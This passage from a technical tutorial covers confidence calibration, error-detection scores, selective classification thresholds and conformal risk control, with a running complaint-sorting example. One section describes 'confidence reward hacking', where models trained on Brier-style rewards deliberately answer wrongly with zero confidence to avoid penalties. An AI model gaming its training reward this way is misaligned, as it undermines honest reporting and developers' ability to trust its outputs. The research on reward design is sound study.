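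Rahimi and colleagues designed such methods using order-preserving functions, which keep the ranking of each input's logits, including any ties. Their construction sorts the logits and computes the gaps between neighbors. For logits of 4, 2 and 1, the gaps are 2 and 1. A small neural network can replace each gap with any positive number, such as 1.2 and 0.9, and can set the lowest logit to any value, such as 1. Adding the gaps back from the bottom gives 3.1, 1.9 and 1, so billing is still first. The network can learn complicated corrections, but it cannot put delivery above billing. A simpler version applies the same increasing function to every logit.

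Their tests show how much this constraint matters:

| Method | Can it change the label? | Average ECE relative to no calibration | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | No | 0.42 | 0 |
| Matrix scaling with regularization | Yes | 0.50 | −1.1 to +0.4 |
| One increasing function for all logits | No | 0.27 | 0 |
| Unconstrained neural network | Yes | 0.66 | −33.4 to 0 |

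The unconstrained network lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 33.4 points from the original classifier's 76.2%. Matrix scaling lowered it much less because the experimenters penalized large departures from a simple scaling. Labels may change even when accuracy doesn't, because newly correct predictions can offset newly wrong ones.

Designers who prefer vector or matrix scaling can still keep the original predictions by taking the calibrated probability of the model's original label, even if another label now has a higher probability. Such a case is worth flagging, because the held-out data suggest that the model makes a systematic error there.

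### Which scores find errors

Researchers have proposed many scores to replace the maximum softmax probability, with mostly disappointing results for image classifiers. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that none of the prevalent methods beat the maximum softmax probability across a range of realistic causes of failure. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found the same for many kinds of medical images. It also found that how well a method improved calibration or recognized unfamiliar inputs was a poor predictor of how well its score detected errors.

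Rounding can give different predictions the same baseline score. Once the top logit is about 17 above the others, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds its probability to exactly 1. *A Call to Reflect* recommends computing the softmax with 64-bit numbers or applying a temperature first.

A score that works well on most models can also fail badly on a particular one. Cattelan and Silva tested 84 ImageNet classifiers and found that many had scores much worse than their accuracy would suggest. One of them, EfficientNet-V2-XL, couldn't reach an error rate of 2% at any coverage. Its selective risk never fell below 5%, and at low coverage the risk rose as the system withheld more. The repair was to normalize the logits of each input and then use the largest one as the score. In its simplest form, the method subtracts the mean of the logits and divides by their length as a vector:

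score = maxₖ (zₖ − mean(z)) / ‖z − mean(z)‖.

For logits of 4, 2 and 1, this gives 0.77. Logits of 8, 4 and 2 also give 0.77, although their maximum softmax probability is 0.98 instead of 0.84. The formula ignores the overall size of the logits, which in some networks is a poor indicator of whether the prediction is right. With a version of the formula tuned on labelled images, EfficientNet-V2-XL reached the 2% error rate at 55.3% coverage, with no change to its weights or predictions. After such tuning, a classifier's accuracy almost entirely determined how well it performed at selective classification, so the apparent differences in how well models' confidence separated right predictions from wrong ones had come mostly from the choice of score.

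These findings are compatible. The maximum softmax probability is a good default, but a designer should plot the selective risk at several levels of coverage before relying on it. If the risk doesn't fall as coverage falls, another score computed from the same logits may fix the problem with little extra computation.

### Scores for language models

A language model's answer to a multiple-choice question can have the same scores as a classifier's prediction, because the model gives a probability to each option letter. For free text, the usual starting point is the log-probability of the answer, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

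ln P(answer) = Σₜ ln P(tokenₜ | question and earlier tokens).

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, its probability is their product, 0.68. Longer answers tend to get lower values, so designers often average the log-probabilities instead, which corresponds to 0.88 per token here. Both scores can understate a model's confidence in a fact, because the model may divide its probability between wordings such as "Paris" and "It is Paris".

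Three other scores are common:

- P(True) comes from a second request. The system shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the token "True".
- Stated confidence, or verbal confidence, is a number or phrase that the model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be right.
- Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question several times.

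To compute semantic entropy, the system samples K answers and uses another model or a matching rule to group those with the same meaning. If a share qₘ of the answers falls into group m, the semantic entropy is −Σₘ qₘ ln qₘ. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) converts it to a confidence between 0 and 1 by taking exp(−entropy). Suppose eight answers form groups of five, two and one. The shares are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, the entropy is 0.90 and the confidence is 0.41. If all eight agreed, the confidence would be 1. Every answer to the question gets the same score, so it would be 0.41 even if the user received the answer that only one sample gave. When the system must score a particular answer, the share of samples that agree with it is more informative.

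| Score | Access needed | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer log-probability | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short request |
| Stated confidence | Text only | One short request, or a few more tokens |
| Semantic entropy | Text only | K sampled answers, plus the comparisons between them |
| Probe on internal activations | The model's weights, plus labelled answers for training | Almost none once trained |

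The probe in the last row is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether an answer is right. Many commercial services return only text, so their customers can use only stated confidence and scores based on repeated sampling.

Semantic entropy can be worth the extra computation for free text. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared scores for three language models on three sets of factual questions. At the same coverage, 59% of the answers withheld using log-probability were wrong, compared with 85% of those withheld using semantic entropy. Part of the difference is probably because semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, so different wordings of the same answer don't count as different answers.

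### Stated confidence and commitment

Stated confidence is easy to obtain, but it may not measure what users think it does. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this in two stages. First, a model answered a question and then, in a separate request, rated how likely its answer was to be right. Neither request mentioned abstaining. In the second stage, the model saw the question and its answer again and chose whether to commit, which would show the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain. Kumaran could then check whether the rating better predicted if the answer was correct or if the model would commit to it.

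The main tests used Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B, all without step-by-step reasoning. They answered up to 2,000 factual questions from SimpleQA, converted to a four-option format, and 500 harder ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro. For the class-based rating, a model chose one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The comparison score was the probability of the chosen answer after temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted to separate questions.

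| Test | Model | Fitted temperature | AUROC, calibrated log-probability | AUROC, class-based stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Gemma 3 27B | 5.1 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| SimpleQA | Gemma 4 31B | 7.8 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 4.1 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen 3 235B | 3.4 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 3 27B | 7.4 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 4 31B | 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
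| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 5.3 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3 235B | 3.8 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The calibrated log-probability separated right from wrong answers better than the class-based rating in all eight cases, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.53 to 0.65. Asking for a number from 0 to 100 didn't solve the problem. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 gave "100" in almost 99% of its valid replies, which makes the number useless for ranking.

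The high temperatures show how overconfident the raw probabilities were. At a temperature of 5, an option with a raw probability of 0.97 drops to 0.45 if the other three options share the rest equally. After scaling, the ECE was between 0.02 and 0.07. The class-based ratings had an ECE between 0.09 and 0.41, but this comparison is unfair because Kumaran did not recalibrate them. The AUROC comparison doesn't have this problem, since it depends only on the order of the scores.

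Stated confidence was much better at predicting whether the model would commit than whether it was correct. Kumaran subtracted each score's AUROC for correctness from its AUROC for the later decision. For class-based ratings, the difference was positive in all eight cases, with a median of 0.13. For the calibrated log-probability, the median was only 0.02.

This difference could arise if stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness and the model abstained whenever the estimate was low. The estimate would then predict abstention very well because low estimates cause abstention, and correctness less well because of the noise. Kumaran tested this by using regression to remove the part of stated confidence explained by the calibrated log-probability. If the remainder were only noise, it should predict nothing. But it still predicted whether the model later abstained, with a median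 AUROC of 0.64, while its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. Stated confidence therefore seems to include information about whether the model will abstain that doesn't help predict whether its answer is right. This test assumes that the log-probability is a good measure of the model's evidence.

Measurements inside Gemma 4 support this interpretation. Kumaran trained simple probes on the activations just after the model's answer, before the model had seen the request to commit or abstain. The probes predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with only about 0.66. Shifting the activations in a direction linked to low stated confidence, but not to low log-probability, made the model abstain more often.

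In four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3 235B with reasoning on), stated confidence also predicted commitment better than correctness, in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test. But the log-probability lost its advantage at predicting correctness. Stated confidence did better in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compute the log-probability. For Qwen 3 on MMLU-Pro, the AUROC was 0.70 for stated confidence and 0.54 for the log-probability. A reasoning model has usually settled on one option by the time it writes its final answer, so the probability of that last token reflects little of its earlier uncertainty.

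The best score depends on the kind of model. Calibrated log-probability is better for a model that answers multiple-choice questions directly, and stated confidence adds little information about whether the answer is correct. For a reasoning model, stated confidence may be the best score that takes little compute, but it should be used only if it proves reliable on labelled cases. A high confidence rating and a willingness to answer may come from the same internal state, so a company should be careful about treating them as separate checks.

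### Training models to state calibrated confidence

Stated confidence might become more useful if developers trained models to report it accurately. Ordinary reinforcement learning for accuracy rewards a right answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0, so a confident error gets the same reward as a hesitant one. A natural remedy is to reward calibration with the Brier score, which penalizes a model that states confidence c by (1 − c)² when it is right and c² when it is wrong. If the model's chance of being right is p, stating c = p minimizes its average penalty.

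Used alone, this reward has a perverse effect. An honest model with a 50% chance of being right states 0.5 and loses 0.25. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states a confidence of 0 loses nothing. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. A method known as RLCR, which Damani and colleagues proposed, avoids it by adding 1 for each right answer:

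reward if right = 1 − (1 − c)², reward if wrong = −c².

If the model states its true chance p of being right, its average reward is now p². This rises with p, so the model gets the most reward by giving its best answer and stating its true confidence. But if the developer doubles the Brier penalty, the average becomes 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below 0.5. On a hard question, the model would then get more reward from a deliberate error with zero confidence than from an honest attempt. Tan and colleagues found that models trained on such rewards did exploit them on some questions in practical datasets, while rewards with the right mathematical form resisted exploitation.

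Results for these methods are mixed. Yu and colleagues compared RLCR with Rewarding Doubt, which trains stated confidence with a logarithmic penalty, and with their own method, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR). CSR doesn't use stated confidence at all. During training, the model answers each question eight times and earns a reward for each right answer. It also earns more when its right answers agree with the other samples and when its wrong answers disagree with them. Semantic entropy should then be low mainly when the answer is right. The averages over four sets of questions, only one of which resembled the training questions, were:

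| Method and score | Llama: ECE / AUROC | Qwen: ECE / AUROC | Mistral: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, semantic entropy | 0.173 / 0.747 | 0.259 / 0.788 | 0.201 / 0.743 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.163 / 0.702 | 0.199 / 0.703 | 0.184 / 0.675 |
| Rewarding Doubt, stated confidence | 0.197 / 0.777 | 0.122 / 0.760 | 0.133 / 0.802 |
| CSR, semantic entropy | 0.108 / 0.834 | 0.111 / 0.868 | 0.130 / 0.805 |

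RLCR's stated confidence was better calibrated than the original models' semantic entropy, but it ranked answers worse for all three models. A system that withholds answers would therefore have done better with the original model and semantic entropy, if generating the extra samples was practical. Yu and colleagues also found that a model trained with RLCR gave different confidence values to answers with the same meaning. CSR had the best average in every column, although its lead over Rewarding Doubt on Mistral was negligible.

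Unlike temperature scaling, these training methods all change the model's answers. After training with Rewarding Doubt, Mistral's accuracy fell from 68% to 55% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from 42% to 19% on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. Rewarding Doubt uses a logarithmic penalty without a separate reward for correct answers. Tan and colleagues show that models can hack this kind of penalty, which may explain the loss, but Yu and colleagues did not test for it. CSR kept Mistral's accuracy on both sets within about one percentage point of the original.

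A company that trains or updates its model also has to recheck the confidence score. Zhang and colleagues found that training for accuracy alone often weakened the model's confidence signals, even as it reduced errors. Refitting a probe on the trained model's activations largely restored the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A temperature fitted to the old model's logits also needs to be refitted, using labelled answers from the new model.

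## Setting the threshold for abstention

Once a company has chosen and calibrated a score, it has to decide how low the score can be before someone checks the prediction. If the company knows what an error and a review each cost, a short calculation gives the best threshold. Otherwise it can use labelled cases to find a threshold that meets a target error rate, as long as it accounts for sampling error.

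### Chow's rule

Suppose an error costs Cₑ, a review costs Cᵣ, and the reviewer always finds the right answer. If a prediction has a probability p of being right, accepting it costs (1 − p)Cₑ on average and reviewing it costs Cᵣ. Accepting is at least as cheap when (1 − p)Cₑ ≤ Cᵣ, so the system should

accept if p ≥ 1 − Cᵣ/Cₑ.

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who designed the character-recognition system with a rejection channel. If sending a complaint to the wrong department costs ten times as much as a review, the threshold is 0.9. For the 10,000 complaints, that threshold leads to 180 errors at 10 units each and 1,000 reviews at 1 unit each, a total of 2,800 units. Accepting every prediction would cost 4,300 units, and reviewing every complaint would cost 10,000.

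The rule concerns the case at the threshold, which is riskier than the average accepted case. With a threshold of 0.9, the company accepts some complaints with a 10% chance of error, but most accepted complaints have much higher scores, so the selective risk is 2%. A company that wants a selective risk of 2% therefore doesn't need a threshold of 0.98.

Chow also showed in 1970 how quickly the benefit of withholding declines. As *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains, the slope of the curve relating errors to rejections equals the chance of error at the threshold. If the company withholds another 100 complaints with scores just above 0.9, it catches about 10 more errors, but if it withholds another 100 with scores just above 0.98, it catches only about 2.

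The rule needs accurate probabilities only near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) defines the cost of a review so that it can vary from case to case. For example, a complaint in a language only one employee reads may cost more to review and should have a lower threshold.

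### When reviewers make mistakes

If the reviewer gets a share e of the cases wrong, a review costs Cᵣ + eCₑ on average, and the rule becomes

accept if p ≥ 1 − Cᵣ/Cₑ − e.

If the reviewer has a 4% error rate and a review costs 3% as much as an error, the threshold is 1 − 0.03 − 0.04 = 0.93. A perfect reviewer at the same cost would raise it to 0.97. With the 4% error rate, accepting a prediction with a score of 0.95 costs 5% as much as an error on average, while reviewing it costs 7%. The review would reduce the chance of an error only from 5% to 4%, which isn't enough to justify its cost.

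The company should measure e on withheld cases, because they are usually harder than the rest. If reviewers get 20% of ambiguous complaints wrong, the threshold for those complaints falls to 0.77, and many that seem to need review most are not worth reviewing. The same formula applies when a stronger model replaces the reviewer, using the model's fee and error rate.

### Reading a threshold from a risk-coverage curve

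Costs are often hard to state. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an automated driving system that must decide when to hand control back to the driver. Instead of specifying costs, they set a target error rate and choose the threshold using a risk-coverage curve, which shows the selective risk at each level of coverage.

To draw the curve, the designer takes labelled cases that were not used in training or calibration and sorts them by score, highest first. After each case, the designer calculates the risk by dividing the number of errors so far by the number of cases so far. If the first four predictions are right, right, wrong and right, the risks are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, so the curve can fall as well as rise. Cases with the same score have to be included at the same time, because no threshold can separate them.

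Suppose the company labels 1,000 new complaints and gets these results:

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors among accepted | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 2 | 40% | 0.5% |
| 0.98 | 600 | 6 | 60% | 1.0% |
| 0.95 | 850 | 15 | 85% | 1.8% |
| 0.90 | 900 | 18 | 90% | 2.0% |
| None | 1,000 | 43 | 100% | 4.3% |

For a target risk of 1%, the company chooses the highest coverage on the curve with a risk of at most 1%. In the table, that is 60%, at a threshold of 0.98. If its staff can check only 150 of every 1,000 complaints, it needs a coverage of 85%, which means a threshold of 0.95 and a risk of 1.8%. If it knows the costs of errors and reviews, it can add them up for each row and choose the threshold with the lowest total. When an error costs ten times as much as a review, that threshold is 0.90, which agrees with Chow's rule. Adding up the costs works even if the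 scores are badly calibrated.

With abstention, the target error rate can be lower than the best possible classifier could achieve by labelling every case. Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava (2024), in *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal*, give an example with two classes that follow overlapping normal distributions, with means of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that has to label every case can't have an error rate below 15.9%, but one that abstains near the middle can reach 5% on the cases it labels. They argue that a little abstention often improves accuracy a lot. In this example, however, the classifier has to withhold its predictions for about 43% of cases if the classes are equally common.

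### Allowing for chance in the measured risk

The observed risk of 1% at a threshold of 0.98 comes from only 6 errors in 600 accepted cases. If the true risk were 2%, the company would expect 12 errors, but it would still see 6 or fewer nearly 5% of the time. The one-sided 95% upper bound is therefore about 2%. In general, if the model makes k errors in m accepted cases, the upper bound is the value of b that solves

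Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of m, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, here 0.05. The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true risk is b. Even a perfect result leaves some doubt. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%, the company needs at least 299 accepted cases without a single error.

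This bound holds for one threshold chosen in advance. If the company tries ten thresholds and picks the best, the chance that at least one of the ten bounds is wrong could be as high as 50%. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct for this by dividing δ by the number of thresholds they try. Their algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, starts in the middle of the sorted scores and computes the upper bound there. If the bound is below the target, it tries a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one, halving the remaining range each time. With n labelled cases this takes about log₂ n steps, or ten for 1,000 complaints. This guarantees that the true selective risk exceeds the bound with probability less than δ.

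The correction makes a large difference in the complaint example:

| Threshold | Observed risk | 95% bound, one threshold | 95% bound, corrected for ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 0.98 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| 0.95 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| 0.90 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |

For a target risk of 2%, the company could use a threshold of 0.90 if it relied on the observed risk, or 0.98 if it relied on the bound for one threshold. None of the four thresholds meets the target under the corrected bounds. With ten times as many labelled cases and the same error rates, the corrected bound at 0.98 would be about 1.4%, which meets the target. The company could also choose a threshold using half of its labelled cases and compute the bound for that threshold on the other half. The bound would then need no correction, but both steps would use fewer cases.

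Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their algorithm on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used about 5,000 images to choose the threshold and another 5,000 for testing, with δ = 0.001. For a target risk of 1%, the test risk was 0.92% at 78.6% coverage. For a target of 5%, it was 4.86% at 96.0% coverage. The test risk stayed below the target at all six levels they tried.

The thresholds worked, but the stated confidence of 99.9% seems too high. For the 1% target, the algorithm accepted about 3,900 of the images used to choose the threshold and made about 31 errors on them. If the true risk were 1%, the chance of so few errors would be about 11%, but 99.9% confidence requires it to be at most 0.1%. For these counts, the paper's formula gives an upper bound on the risk of about 1.3% even before the correction, while the paper reports 0.99%. Anyone who reuses the method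 should recompute the bound from the counts.

### What conformal risk control adds

Conformal risk control applies to any loss between 0 and 1, not only to a count of errors. A company could assign a loss of 0.2 to a complaint sent to a neighboring department and 1 to a missed safety warning. If L₁ to Lₙ are the losses on n labelled cases, the method chooses the lowest threshold for which

(L₁ + … + Lₙ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

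where α is the target. The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next case as if it had the worst possible loss. The average loss on new cases is then at most α.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the conditions for this guarantee. The labelled cases and the new case must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The loss on a case must also never increase as the threshold rises. A loss of 1 for each accepted error satisfies this second condition, because raising the threshold can only remove accepted errors. With 1,000 labelled complaints and a target of 1%, the method allows at most nine accepted errors, so the threshold lies between 0.95 and 0.98. But the 1% limit applies to accepted errors as a share of all complaints, and at 60% coverage that could be 1.7% of the accepted ones.

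Selective risk itself doesn't satisfy the second condition. Suppose a system accepts 200 cases, and its only two errors have the highest scores. If it raises the threshold and accepts only 100 cases, the risk rises from 1% to 2%. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, warns that the ordinary method can fail arbitrarily badly with such losses, and derives a guarantee that depends on how stable the threshold is. If the target risk is α, the accuracy among accepted cases is at least

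1 − α − 2 max(α, 1 − α) E[K] / (n + 1).

K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the sorted list when one labelled case is removed, and E[K] is its average. With 1,000 cases, a target risk of 10% and an average K of 3, the allowance is about half a percentage point. K is usually small if the score ranks cases well, because the running error rate then crosses the target quickly instead of hovering around it.

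Angelopoulos compared three methods on ImageNet with 1,000 labelled images and a target accuracy of 90%. Accuracy was very slightly below 90% without the allowance and slightly above it with an estimated allowance of 0.6 points. The third method, Learn-then-Test, was much more cautious and its results varied more, partly because its guarantee is stronger: the threshold it sets meets the target 90% of the time. A conformal guarantee holds only on average across possible sets of labelled cases, so a company with an unlucky set can miss its target. The allowance is also estimated by resampling the labelled data, and Angelopoulos has not proved that such estimates are always reliable.

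Selecting confident cases before applying a conformal method can break the exchangeability between the labelled cases and the new one. Xu, Guo and Wei (2026), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, restore it by including the new case when they compute the selection threshold. Their system then gives each accepted case a set of possible labels, such as "billing or delivery", rather than a single label. The exact version has to recompute the threshold for every new case, so they also offer a faster version with a slightly more conservative guarantee.

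### Comparing scores over the whole curve

To compare two scores without choosing a threshold, researchers summarize the entire risk-coverage curve in one number:

| Measure | What it averages over all coverage levels | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AURC (area under the risk-coverage curve) | Errors as a share of accepted cases | A few errors at the top of the ranking can dominate it |
| Excess AURC | The same, minus the value for a perfect ordering of the same predictions | Same weakness, and it still depends on accuracy |
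| AUGRC (area under the generalized risk-coverage curve) | Accepted errors as a share of all cases | Includes coverage levels that a particular user may never need |

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposed the AUGRC to address the first weakness. In a test set of 1,000 cases, an error with the highest confidence score adds about 11 times as much to the AURC as an error in the middle of the ranking, but only twice as much to the AUGRC. In one test on CIFAR-10, the AURC favored a method with lower accuracy and worse ranking quality than its rival. The rival had made 446 errors, four of them at very high confidence. Such errors tended to occur on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images, so the AURC was partly measuring faults in the labels.

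The AUGRC has a simple relation to accuracy, a, and ranking quality:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

The complaint sorter is 95.7% accurate. If its confidence scores were random, accepted errors would make up 2.15% of all complaints, averaged over all coverage levels. This average would be 0.09% if every correct prediction scored higher than every error, and 0.71% with an AUROC of 0.85.

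The choice of measure often affects which score looks best. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores on six sets of images, replacing the AURC with the AUGRC changed the top three on five of the sets. The AUGRC is the better choice for general comparisons. But all three measures count performance at 10% coverage, which doesn't matter to a company that knows it will accept about 90% of cases. That company should compare the selective risk at 90% coverage instead.

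### What keeps the risk from falling further

At 90% coverage, the complaint sorter's selective risk is 2 points above that of a perfect ordering. Rabanser and Papernot call this difference the selective-classification gap and show that it is at most the sum of five terms:

| Source of the gap | Example for the complaint sorter | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the task | The text doesn't show which department is right | Repeated or cleaner labels |
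| Limits of the model | The model is too simple to learn the true pattern | A larger or better model |
| Ranking error | A doubtful prediction has a higher score than a safe one | A score that uses more information |
| Chance in a finite sample | The company has only 1,000 labelled complaints | More labelled cases |
| Imperfect training and distribution shift | A new service leads to new kinds of complaints | Better training, or data from the new conditions |

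Part of the gap can be impossible to close. If 40% of complaints with the same wording belong to delivery and the rest to billing, no score can separate the ones the model will get wrong from the ones it will get right. The terms also overlap, so they don't divide the gap into exact shares. For example, a better model often ranks its own predictions better too.

Rabanser and Papernot tested three networks on 100 classes of small photographs. Temperature scaling greatly improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. An ensemble of five networks reduced the gap the most, because averaging their outputs changed how the cases ranked by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot also suggest training a second model to predict the original model's errors. If it predicts them better than the existing score does, the score is missing useful information and could be improved.

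Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, asked what the best possible score would be. They treat abstention as a statistical test between two hypotheses, "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong". The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, implies that the best score is the likelihood ratio

s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x),

where p_c(x) is how common inputs like x are among the model's right predictions and p_w(x) is how common they are among its wrong ones. Among all rules that withhold the same share of right predictions, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong ones. Any score that puts cases in the same order is equally good.

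Heng and Soh conclude that the maximum softmax probability is optimal if it is calibrated. This holds only if the score equals the chance of being right for each input. Ordinary calibration requires the two to match only on average over the inputs that share a score, so even the flat score of 0.7 is calibrated in that sense.

Nobody knows the true ratio, so Heng and Soh estimate it by measuring whether an input is closer to training cases the model got right or to those it got wrong. They then add the logit margin. The table shows a rescaled AURC, which is 0 for a perfect ordering and 1 for a random one. Most tests mix ordinary inputs with ones that differ from the training data, such as sketches or corrupted photographs.

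| Model and test | Maximum softmax | Logit margin | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, seven image tests | 0.387 | 0.200 | 0.163 |
| EVA, four image tests | 0.264 | 0.172 | 0.157 |
| DistilBERT, shifted product reviews | 0.401 | 0.410 | 0.387 |

CLIP, which matches images to text descriptions, benefited the most. But the logit margin alone provided more than 80% of the improvement for both image models and requires no training data. For the reviews, all the methods performed about equally well. A designer should therefore try the logit margin first and add the distances only if they help on labelled cases.

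### Thresholds at new sites and in later periods

All of these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the labelled ones. Ianni, Soans and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting the Pathology Lab*, tested what happens when they differ. Their system sorted slides of skin tissue into four diagnostic groups. They set three thresholds on slides from one laboratory, aiming for accuracies of 90%, 95% and 98%, then applied them unchanged to 13,537 slides from three other laboratories with different scanners and staining methods. Without a threshold, accuracy at the three laboratories was 78%.

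| Accuracy at the first laboratory | Accuracy at the other three | Coverage at the other three |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83% | 83% |
| 95% | 94% | 46% |
| 98% | 98% | 20% |

At the strictest threshold, the system kept its accuracy but withheld four out of five specimens. At the loosest, the error rate among accepted specimens was 17% instead of the expected 10%. Ianni and colleagues conclude that the thresholds generalize, but only the stricter two did. The test was also easier than a real move to a new site, because they had first fine-tuned the final classifier on about 520 slides from each new laboratory.

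More recent models have similar problems. When Rabanser and Papernot tested a cancer detector on images from a different hospital, its accuracy at each level of coverage fell further below what a perfect ordering would achieve. A new threshold can't restore the old balance between risk and coverage in that case, because the score has become worse at separating right from wrong predictions. For EVA, Heng and Soh's best score had an AURC of 2.3% on ordinary photographs and 5.1% when the test included corrupted ones.

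A threshold can also become outdated at the same site without a visible sign. Suppose the company launches a new service, and complaints about it make up 10% of the accepted complaints. If the model gets 20% of these wrong and still gets 2% of the others wrong, the selective risk rises to 3.8%. Coverage may stay at 90%, because the model's confidence scores are high for the new complaints too.

The company can discover this only by checking accepted cases. If it audits a random sample of 600 accepted complaints and finds 6 errors or fewer, the upper bound on the risk is still about 2%. At a true risk of 3.8%, it would expect to find about 23 errors. It should repeat the check at every new site, after every model update and at regular intervals.

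### Coverage and risk by group

A threshold can lower the overall risk and still leave some groups of people with many errors. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five image and text datasets in which models tend to rely on a misleading cue. In one dataset of chest X-rays, most patients with fluid around the lungs already have a chest tube. A model can learn to rely on the tube and miss the fluid in untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

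Average accuracy rose in all five datasets as the models abstained more, but the group with the lowest accuracy benefited less or not at all. On MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, widening the gap between the two from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where the model predicts hair color and can use gender as a cue, the worst group's accuracy fell as the threshold rose.

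Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the model's confidence when its prediction is right and the negative of that confidence when it is wrong. Raising the threshold removes the cases with margins closest to zero. If a model gets most of a group's cases wrong, the remaining cases are mostly confident errors, and accuracy within the group falls. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions that includes the normal distribution, raising the threshold increases accuracy if accuracy starts above 50% and decreases it if accuracy starts below 50%.

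They also checked whether the difference was larger than the overall numbers of right and wrong predictions would imply. For each threshold, they accepted as many right and as many wrong predictions as before, but picked them at random, regardless of group. The worst group did substantially better under this random selection than under the models' own confidence scores.

As a remedy, they tested training the model to minimize its loss on the worst group. This made accuracy more similar across groups before any abstention, and accuracy on the worst group then improved consistently as coverage fell. The method needs group labels during training, which many companies don't have. Ndaoud and colleagues cite two later methods that turn an existing classifier into a fairer selective one (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021; Rava and colleagues, 2024).

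Whatever the training method, a company should report coverage and selective risk for each group. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 complaints are in Spanish:

| Language | Complaints | Error rate without a threshold | Coverage | Accepted errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9,000 | 3.7% | 91% | 108 of 8,200 | 1.3% |
| Spanish | 1,000 | 10.0% | 80% | 72 of 800 | 9.0% |
| All | 10,000 | 4.3% | 90% | 180 of 9,000 | 2.0% |

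The threshold removes almost two thirds of the risk for English speakers but only a tenth for Spanish speakers, and the difference in risk between the two groups grows from 6.3 to 7.7 points. Spanish speakers also wait for a review more than twice as often. Raising the threshold for Spanish complaints might reduce errors, but it would make those customers wait longer, and it would not help if the errors on their complaints have the highest scores. A sudden drop in one group's coverage needs investigation, because someone may have deliberately lowered the group's scores to deny it service.

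Small groups need their own labelled samples. Of the 1,000 complaints the company labelled to set its threshold, perhaps 80 would be accepted and in Spanish. If the model got 7 of those wrong, the observed risk would be about 9%, but the 95% upper bound would be 16%.

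## Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers

Withholding a prediction prevents an error only if the reviewer gets the case right. In the complaint example, the company's staff review 1,000 of the 10,000 complaints, and the model has mislabelled 250 of those. If the reviewers get 4% wrong, 40 errors remain. Adding the model's 180 confident errors on the other 9,000 complaints gives 220, about half of the 430 that the model would make alone. If the reviewers get 20% wrong, the total is 380, and the company has paid for 1,000 reviews to remove 50 errors.

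### The review procedure

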